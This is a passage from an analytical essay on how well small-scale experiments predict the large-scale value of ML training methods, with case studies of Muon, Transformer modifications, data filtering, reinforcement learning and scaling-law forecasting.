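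| Multi-query attention, November 2019 | about 10^19 (Greenblatt's figure) | text generation 12x faster | Google's PaLM, 2022 |

On this evidence, the claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop is wrong for the Transformer and multi-query attention, and doubtful for mixture of experts. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that developers took between two and eight years to use these methods in very large models and had to solve further problems along the way.

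### How large a small experiment is

Calling these experiments small also depends on hindsight. The larger Transformer used about 2% of the compute of the older system it matched. By the 1% standard, someone who holds the frontier view could fairly count the Transformer as a discovery made near the frontier of its day, at least within machine translation.

In reply to Davidson, Josephson argued that the experiments leading laboratories call small have grown. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of modern chips is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than anyone outside a large company could afford a few years ago. He thinks such mid-scale experiments are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. This concedes much to the early-signal view, because the two sides then disagree mainly about how large the mid-scale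 tests have to be.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how fast experiments have grown, using 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute behind the experiments in the original paper. Half of the innovations took less than 10^21 FLOPs, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in today's largest runs. Nine of these needed almost no training compute, and most of the nine were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

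The newer innovations took much more compute. Seven of the eight from 2024 used over 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts used 1.2 × 10^23, roughly 10,000 times Greenblatt's figure for the original. Greenblatt accepts that the modern versions probably depended on larger experiments, but says it is unclear how much those refinements add.

Leaving out the nine, Barnett found that the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, or about 660-fold over seven years. Frontier runs growing fourfold a year would have increased about 16,000-fold over the same period, so the typical experiment shrank about 25-fold relative to the frontier. If useful experiments had to stay at a fixed fraction of the largest run, the two would have grown at the same rate.

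The comparison isn't decisive because Barnett's list has its own biases. He counted only successful innovations and only the experiments their authors published, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also measured the compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to look for the smallest experiment that would work.

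### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

The Muon optimizer's path from a small experiment to very large models is recent and well documented. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Runs at the start of the contest took 45 minutes, which is only about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs even with the chips at full speed.

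AdamW, the standard optimizer, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon computes the change for a whole matrix of parameters together. Muon keeps a running average, M, of the directions that would have reduced recent errors. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each one. Muon drops Σ and applies UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength so that a few strong ones don't dominate the update. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

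Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tried Muon on larger models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At first, Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some parameters grew too large for the chips' number format to represent precisely. They fixed this by adding weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and was already standard in AdamW.

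The researchers showed the effect in a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon improved faster than AdamW at first, but its lead later shrank, and Muon with weight decay did better than both by the end. This run took about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, which is about 25 times the compute of a contest run but 1/200,000 of that used in the largest current runs.

They also found that the size of Muon's changes depended on the shape of each matrix. For a full-rank matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a parameter is

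1/√(max(A, B))

so a matrix 16,000 wide changes a quarter as much per step as one 1,000 wide. In a small model the matrices are similar enough for this to do little harm, but in a large one the biggest matrices learn too slowly. Multiplying each change by √(max(A, B)) removes the effect. With both repairs, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute in models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, though the saving may be smaller in larger models.

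Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also trained a copy with AdamW for the first 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored higher on 10 of 11 tests. Its largest lead was in coding (37.2 against 29.3 on one test), and the two scored nearly the same on a broad knowledge test.

| Step | Approximate training compute (FLOPs) | Result |
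|---|---|---|
| Speed contest | up to 2 × 10^19 | Muon trains faster than AdamW |
| 800-million-parameter test | 5 × 10^20 | original Muon loses ground, and weight decay restores its lead |
| Moonlight at 1.2 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | ahead of AdamW on 10 of 11 tests |
| Moonlight, complete | 8 × 10^22 | better than similar models trained on as much text |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | training completed without sudden jumps in loss |

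Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a much larger model released in 2025, with a modified version of Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its training covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss. GLM-4.5, from another Chinese developer, also used Muon. Neither model provides a controlled comparison, because nobody trained a second copy with AdamW. The best large comparison is in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which tested two mixture-of-experts designs at up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Muon matched or beat AdamW in both, and its lead grew when the model processed more text per update, as large runs do to keep many chips busy.

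The extra compute Muon needs can change with scale too. An early estimate was that it would add 0.5% to the compute of a run the size of Llama 3's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. *Dion* (2025) disputes this because the estimate assumes that no two chips repeat the same work, whereas many did in the implementation available at the time. A contest on eight chips would not have revealed this extra compute.

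Muon fits the investment version of the early-signal view well. The contest result correctly suggested that Muon was promising but made it look more ready than it was, and a test 25 times larger was enough to show what needed fixing. Muon fits the prediction version less well, because extrapolating the early results linearly would have missed the problem with growing parameter values.

### How many of the contest's ideas spread

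Muon is famous because it worked, so its history can't show how often new ideas from a small contest go on to succeed. In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set in the contest since May 2024, providing a total against which to count the successes. The 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up.

Most records used ideas from elsewhere. METR counted one invented idea, Muon, among the first 20 records and classed 33% of the later records as invented. That makes about 20 invented ideas, of which Muon is the only one that METR names as having spread to large models. One success in 20 is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

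| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6x |

The 5% could understate how many of the ideas would work at scale. Nearly all the invented ideas date from after January 2025, so large developers have had little time to try them, and those that did may not have said so. Some may suit only a small GPT-2. But the 5% overstates how often a new idea succeeds, because the records leave out everything that contestants tried without setting a record. METR's classification also rests on one researcher's judgement, with help from an AI coding tool.

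Even a 5% success rate could be worthwhile for a developer choosing what to test. If a medium-sized test costs $1 million, testing all 20 ideas costs $20 million, and one that halves the compute for a $100 million training run saves $50 million. But most of the contest's progress came from already-published ideas, so the 31-fold speed-up is weak evidence of how quickly people invent methods that transfer.

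### Methods that need a capable model

Muon helped small models from the start. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends much more on the model it starts from. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to strengthen. The probability that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

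| Chance of success per attempt | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

A model with a 0.1% success rate therefore learns from about one problem in 60, and one with a 10% success rate learns from four in five. A researcher who tried the method only on the weaker model could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

In its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained largely with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching a smaller model to reason. A 32-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 73% when it was instead trained on answers from R1, a form of distillation. Direct reinforcement learning had worked much better on DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter model, raising its score from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek concluded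 that smaller models do better by learning from a stronger one.

Later work suggests that size was only part of the reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a model with just 7 billion parameters scored 43% on the same competition after direct reinforcement learning. The model's developers had already trained it on a large amount of mathematics. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 43% and DeepSeek's 47% is about one problem.

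In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what this training adds by giving models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. Reinforcement learning mostly made the tested models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally, which would explain why the starting model matters so much. Distillation could also teach them new solutions.

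Forethought adds that reinforcement learning on small models levels off far below what larger and longer-trained models reach. It says nobody has measured the effect of scale cleanly, because reinforcement learning is the last of several training stages that all affect the result, and because its main benefit is probably on problems unlike those used in training, for which there is no agreed measure.

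Reinforcement learning from human feedback proved useful in smaller models than people often assume. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. A test on GPT-2 might still have shown little benefit for a general assistant, but the method worked on a fairly small model once that model could follow simple instructions.

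For methods like these, the smallest useful experiment depends on what the model can already do. Researchers can learn more from a small model by choosing easier problems or by first training it on relevant text. This reduces the compute needed for a first signal, but it doesn't show how much a far stronger model would gain on hard problems.

### Judging from famous successes

Because all these cases are successes, they show only how often methods that worked at large scale had looked good in small tests. A laboratory needs to know how often methods that look good in small tests will work at large scale, and that rate can be much lower. In the earlier example of staged testing, 67% of the good ideas passed the small test, but only 8% of the ideas that passed were good.

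The way laboratories choose ideas makes the first number look even better. Foley and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, saying that researchers there test ideas at small scale, try the ones that work at medium scale, and then move the successful ones into larger experiments. Any method that reaches the final model this way must have looked good in a small test, regardless of how well small tests predict results at larger scale. An idea that helps only at large scale would have failed the first test and so would not appear on any list of breakthroughs.

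Greenblatt acknowledges that his three examples are also biased because they are unusually large single advances. A 10x gain is easier to notice in a small experiment than a 1.1x gain, and large advances are more likely to help over a wide range of scales. He took the examples from the study he was criticising, so they are a fair reply to its claims about the biggest breakthroughs, but they are a poor guide to the many small gains that make up most of a laboratory's daily work.

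Foley and colleagues' sample has much the same problem, because they chose methods that kept appearing in successive models. A fair test would start from a list of ideas made before anyone knew the results and run all of them at large scale, including those that failed in small experiments. No laboratory has published such a test. The nearest substitute is to look at methods that did well in small experiments and that researchers later tried in larger ones, whether or not the methods became famous.

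## Methods that won in small tests and faded in larger ones

Optimizers are a good place to look for methods that won in small tests and later disappointed, because researchers have invented many of them and nearly always compare them with AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) lists ten whose inventors claimed speed-ups of 1.4x to 3x, with eight claiming 2x. Large developers had mostly stayed with AdamW, apart from Moonshot, which used a version of Muon for Kimi K2.

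### Optimizers

Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 tokens of training text per parameter. In models of up to 520 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models. They measured speed-up by how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

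No alternative to AdamW gave more than a 1.4x speed-up. The speed-up from Muon and from Soap, a related optimizer, fell from about 1.3x in the smallest models to 1.1x in the largest. In the largest models, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten standard tests (66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

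Much of the claimed 2x speedup came from comparing new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many inventors had run AdamW at the settings published for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made AdamW up to twice as fast in a 100-million-parameter model.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the decline. In models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found that Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a gain of about 1.4x at every size. The gain held only when they reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width and scaled the learning rate by a rule derived for each optimizer. When they scaled Muon's settings in a way that suits AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x.

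That is close to what Wen and colleagues measured. They treated the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needs to change with model size, and at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW. Part of the decline they found may therefore also come from a badly tuned Muon. But Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, so they can't rule out a decline in longer runs.

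| Study | Model size (parameters) | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 1.9x |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | about 1.3x, falling to 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4x throughout |

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale, while that of a new optimizer, ADANA, grows to about 1.4x. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports an advantage of about 1.1x for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2x to 1.3x for a version that holds the size of weight matrices fixed. This version starts slightly behind and pulls ahead late in training, so a developer judging by half-finished runs would have rejected it. It also beat AdamW at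 8 billion parameters, though the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand.

Developers have adopted Muon without waiting for an answer. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the frontier-scale model DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon with a more accurate version of its central calculation. This suggests that DeepSeek expected some gain but, as with Kimi K2, it doesn't show how large the gain was.

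### Data filtering

Developers train language models largely on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and usually discard most of it as low quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five common filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

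The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with a lot. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five.

The researchers then compared the unfiltered text with one filtered version, RefinedWeb, on larger samples. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform RefinedWeb grew much faster than the sample size. The compute figures below follow from the number of passes over the sample.

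| Unfiltered text (tokens) | Passes before it beats RefinedWeb | Approximate compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 6 × 10^20 |

Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would come near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current run. The projection extrapolates to 24,000 times more text than their biggest sample. At four passes over the text, it implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

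The gain from filtering therefore fades when a developer has enough compute to exhaust the good text, not simply because a run is large. This happens soonest with the strictest filters. DCLM-Baseline, one of those tested, leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, too few for a trillion-parameter model under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, even with repetition. A small experiment with text to spare can't reveal this problem.

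The experiments covered only dense models and ordinary pretraining, without synthetic text. If developers can generate good text cheaply, they will run out of training data later, and the crossover could move further away.

### Changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and tested them at around 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mainly minor changes, changes that added parameters or slowed the model, and changes first developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

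Nearly all these tests used one model size, so they show that gains failed to carry over to other code and tasks, not that they faded with scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) varied the size, training over 100 models with ten designs, and found that the best design changed with the amount of compute. The table gives the loss for four of the designs. The plain Transformer ranged from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and the other designs differed somewhat from it in parameters and compute at each named size.

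| Size | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated activation | Switch (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.01 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

The Evolved Transformer was designed by a search program, making it an early product of automated research. It did slightly better than the plain Transformer at the smallest size and worse at all the others. Performer, a design for handling long texts efficiently, also scaled badly. Its loss fell by 2.7% between the base and large sizes, compared with 8.4% for the plain Transformer.

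Gated activations are now part of the standard design, and later studies found that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. But a reader in 2022 could have dismissed these methods too, based on the last two columns of the table. The lead of gated activations shrank from 0.12 to nothing, and Switch, a mixture-of-experts model, went from far ahead to behind. Tay and colleagues had warned that they had scaled up their largest Switch model poorly.

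The main finding from 2021 has held up better. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings for every model, and scored the results on 12 tests. The scores from three runs of the unmodified model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell below it by more than two, and seven were within two. After a strict correction for running 19 comparisons, only the improvements from Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant.

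The team then retrained some of the models at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed to train. Seven other promising changes still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Their average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points. This increase seems to support the use of small tests, although all seven gains are measured against one baseline run, and an unusually poor run would inflate them all.

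### Why gains fade and how to find out early

Some changes remove a limit that only small models have. Mohri and colleagues explain the filtering result with a simple linear model of rank r, which limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the data mix unrelated tasks, the lowest achievable error is

noise + the sum of σ_j² for all j > r

where σ_j is the strength of the j-th strongest pattern. Once r is at least the number of patterns, the sum is zero, so irrelevant data no longer displace anything useful and removing them brings no gain. To detect this kind of fading, researchers can repeat the comparison at three or more sizes and see whether the gain shrinks. For data, they also need to scale down the supply of text along with the model and keep training for several passes.

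A gain can also fade for a more mundane reason, which is that the baseline was badly tuned. Small tuning errors matter because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues note that at a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a proposed change to Muon's weight decay in very small models and reports that poor tuning had exaggerated the gain about tenfold. The small remaining gain grew with model size, though this trend is based on only three sizes.

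The remedy is to give the old method as many tuning runs as the new one, then double and halve the important settings at each size to check that neither method improves. Tests of training data need the same care. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets in a 125-million-parameter model. Tuning for every dataset takes a lot of compute, so they suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

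A gain can also disappear because the large model already uses something that does the same job. Ablations of older components showed how much gains can overlap. In newer tests at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, a simple variant of AdamW. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two changes to attention gained 0.5 and 0.4 points separately but only 0.2 together, although differences this small could be noise. Researchers can check for overlap by adding the new method to the full current recipe instead of a plain baseline, and by comparing it with the rival method that needs the least compute.

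Luck matters more as researchers test more changes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 19 passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. Given the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, the best of 19 useless changes would typically appear to gain about 0.4 points. The best of 1,000 would appear to gain about 0.7, as much as HybridNorm did in its single run at 1.2 billion parameters. Researchers can detect such false winners by rerunning them with new random seeds and leaving the original score out of the average. Softpick passed a similar check, averaging a gain of 0.9 points over three runs.

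Other methods fail because they make large runs unstable. All three attempts to train HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. The model had 28 layers instead of 24, and the method belongs to a family in which activations are known to grow with depth. Gradient size, a common warning sign, looked normal until just before the collapse. A short run at the planned depth and full learning rate would have exposed the problem using about 8% of the compute of a complete run.

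A method can also need fewer operations but take more time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW in image models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports a similar reversal in small language models, where Muon did better in every comparison on equal data and AdamW did better on training time. Much of the extra time depends on the implementation, and Wen and colleagues cite work that puts the overhead below 10% when Muon is implemented well. Timing a few hundred steps on the cluster planned for the large run would be enough to measure the overhead there.

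### What laboratory staff can tell outsiders

The largest public comparison of Muon with AdamW used about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 1/10,000 of what Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest current run. For larger comparisons, outsiders depend mostly on what laboratory staff choose to say. For example, OpenAI's Alex Paino has said that many innovations look good only at small scale. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a summary of a panel discussion in which he took part, says he specialised in pretraining data and led the machine-learning side of the project.

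Paino's account deserves some weight because he saw the results of experiments that nobody outside OpenAI could run. A company preparing such an expensive model also has a strong reason to tune its baselines well, so bad tuning is less likely to explain all the failures he had in mind. His remark is good evidence that gains still fade at scales no public study has reached.

Outsiders can't tell from the remark how often these methods fade. "Many" could mean half of the ideas OpenAI tried or a few dozen out of thousands, and the remark leaves out how small the tests were and why the ideas failed. People also tend to remember a promising idea that failed expensively better than one that worked as expected.

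Jeff Dean's description of testing at Google also doesn't show how often methods that win in small tests fail in larger ones. Google's use of medium-sized tests suggests that some do, but Google would want those tests whether 10% or 90% failed. Companies have little reason to publish these failure rates, because a list of failed ideas would save their competitors money. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Tencent, did publish failures, but only of other people's published methods in fairly small models.

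### How common false positives are

Failure rates differ widely across the published studies, partly because the studies define failure differently. The first row below uses Zhao and colleagues' estimate that about five of the changes tested in 2021 brought a meaningful improvement.

| Methods tested | What counts as failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes tested by Narang and colleagues | no meaningful gain in another codebase | roughly 35 of 40 |
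| Six changes that did well at 1.2 billion parameters | no gain, or failed training, at 3 billion | 1 of 6 |
| The two of those six that passed the strict correction | the same | 1 of 2 |
| Muon and Soap at 1.2 billion parameters | no speed-up left | 0 of 2 |
| Muon and Soap at 1.2 billion parameters | less than half of the original speed-up left | 2 of 2 |
| Five data filters | worse than no filter, given enough compute | 5 of 5 |

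The samples are also tiny. One failure in six is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to 64%. Moving from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same amount of text raises compute only 2.5-fold, whereas a laboratory may need a gain to hold across a 100,000-fold increase. Researchers also chose well-known methods that others had already tested and published, rather than a random sample.

Even a perfect record of past tests wouldn't give a rate that applies everywhere, because the rate depends on the quality of the ideas going in. Let p be the share of ideas that would work at large scale, s the share of those that pass the small test, and q the share of the other ideas that pass it anyway. The share of winners that are false positives is

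(1 − p)·q / [(1 − p)·q + p·s]

With a fairly good test, where s is 80% and q is 5%, the results are as follows.

| Ideas that would work at large scale | False positives among the winners |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 86% |

In practice q is probably above 5%, because it includes both lucky results and gains that are real in small models but fade in larger ones. A laboratory that tests only its best researchers' favourite ideas might be near the top of the table. If it then had AI agents test a hundred times as many ideas, most of them weaker, its false-positive rate could rise from 13% to 86% with no change in the test.

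## How well small runs forecast large ones

A lab that gets too many false positives can learn more from its small tests by comparing the old and new methods at several model sizes and extrapolating the trends to the size it plans to build.

### Fitting and checking a curve

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a series of model sizes, each several times larger than the last, and decide how much text each will train on.
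2. At every size, try many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per update). Keep the best run.
3. Fit a scaling law to the best losses.
4. Extend the curve to the next size up and record the predicted loss.
5. Train a model of that size. If its loss misses the prediction by more than runs normally vary, find out why before going any larger.

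In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. Whether a scaling law appeared depended on how many settings they tried.

| Settings tried at each size | Resulting fit |
|---|---|
| 4 | no scaling law visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
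| 256 | accurate |

Small models need more careful tuning than large ones because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An untuned small model is therefore further from its best loss than an untuned large one, which makes the curve of loss against model size look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic.

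Small runs take very little compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle, whether a Transformer should normalise values before or after each layer. Their searches at three sizes used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters and favoured normalising before, which is now standard. But the extended curves alone couldn't settle the question, because the result depended on how they were fitted. Normalising after seemed to win eventually, at untested sizes, if each design had its own irreducible loss, but normalising before stayed ahead if both shared one. The team gave more weight to results near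 the data and to how hard normalising after was to tune. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, unlike a laboratory testing a new idea.

### Adjusting settings as models grow

Nobody can try 256 settings on a frontier model, so researchers have to carry over settings from smaller models. They can't simply copy the learning rate, because one that suits a narrow model can make a wide one unstable. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, and Adam-type optimizers change every parameter by roughly the same amount however wide the layer is. In a layer with eight times as many inputs, eight times as many changes add up, mostly in the same direction, so the output moves about eight times as far.

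The best-known remedy is muP (maximal update parametrization). *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes how to use it to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. In the version that *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tests, making the model m times wider means dividing the learning rate in its main matrices by m and the starting values by √m. Going from a width of 128 to 1,024, for example, cuts the learning rate to an eighth and the starting values to about a third. With these rules, the best learning rate for the small model tends to stay the best as width increases, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) tries to explain why.

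The original muP rules cover only width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* reports that, in image models, these rules transferred settings well to wider models but not to a much deeper one. Newer versions also adjust for depth, with mixed results. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tests two of these versions with a combination of the Muon and AdamW optimizers, and only one kept the best learning rate roughly constant as models got deeper. Training length also matters. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which muP helped mainly early in training, unless researchers also adjusted weight decay.

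A new method may need its own transfer rule, as Muon did in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Researchers can instead measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones.

### How errors grow with distance

In the earlier example, the new method has a 2x gain at 10^18 FLOPs, and the exponent is 0.08 for the old method (b) and 0.10 for the new one (b′). Suppose researchers know everything exactly except b′, and their estimate of it could be 5% too high or too low.

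| Compute of the old method (FLOPs) | Gain if b′ is 0.095 | Gain if b′ is 0.10 | Gain if b′ is 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4.1x | 5.0x | 6.0x |
| 10^23 | 12x | 20x | 31x |
| 10^26 | 37x | 80x | 161x |

The range widens quickly, but every forecast in the table supports adopting the method. For a 1.11x gain with both exponents at 0.08, the same error would give forecasts anywhere between 0.6x and 1.9x at 10^23, and some of those would not support adopting it.

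The forecast depends on the ratio of the two exponents, so an error that shifts both by the same percentage cancels out. Errors in opposite directions add up, and a 5% error in each exponent could move the 20x forecast to anywhere from 8x to 48x. It's therefore worth rerunning the old method with the same data and code as the new one, even if someone has already published results for it.

Small models also give poor estimates of the irreducible loss, because their own losses are too far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. At a large enough scale, the predicted difference between two methods depends almost entirely on these poorly estimated constants.

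The choice of formula also affects forecast accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with a newer one. The two had similar errors in the longest extrapolations (2.5 and 2.3) when fitted to a full set of runs. The older formula had an error of 9.8 and the newer one 1.6 when they were fitted to an L-shaped selection of the same runs.

### Forecasting GPT-4

The most famous successful forecast was for a single model, GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code excluded from the training data.

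OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

This is strong evidence that developers can forecast the loss of a recipe they have built to scale smoothly, and OpenAI had made smooth scaling a main aim of the project. Choosing between two recipes takes more precision. A forecast that looks excellent on a graph could still have a 1% error in the reducible loss, which would hide a 1.11x gain. OpenAI describes its forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

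### Ranking datasets

A better test for a laboratory is how often the option that does best in small models also does best in large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ranked the collections by the largest models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests, then checked how well the smaller models' results predicted that ranking.

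Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. The predictions were wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 collections, though many of those were presumably close calls. Even at 1 billion parameters, the scores of repeated runs could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

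Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. Ranking at one size can't predict that one dataset will overtake another, but the fitted curves added errors of their own. The researchers set learning rates and batch sizes by general rules instead of tuning them for each model. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that more tuning could have improved the fits, but nobody has tested this on the same data.

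Scoring the small models differently helped more. A small model often gets a hard question wrong whichever text it trained on, but the probability it gives to the right answer still varies with that text. Using this probability as the score made five well-known benchmarks, including two of programming, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks remained close to guessing.

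These results favour the early-signal view, but the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is only about a 45-fold increase in compute.

### Extrapolating long reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, the usual measure is the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

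R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

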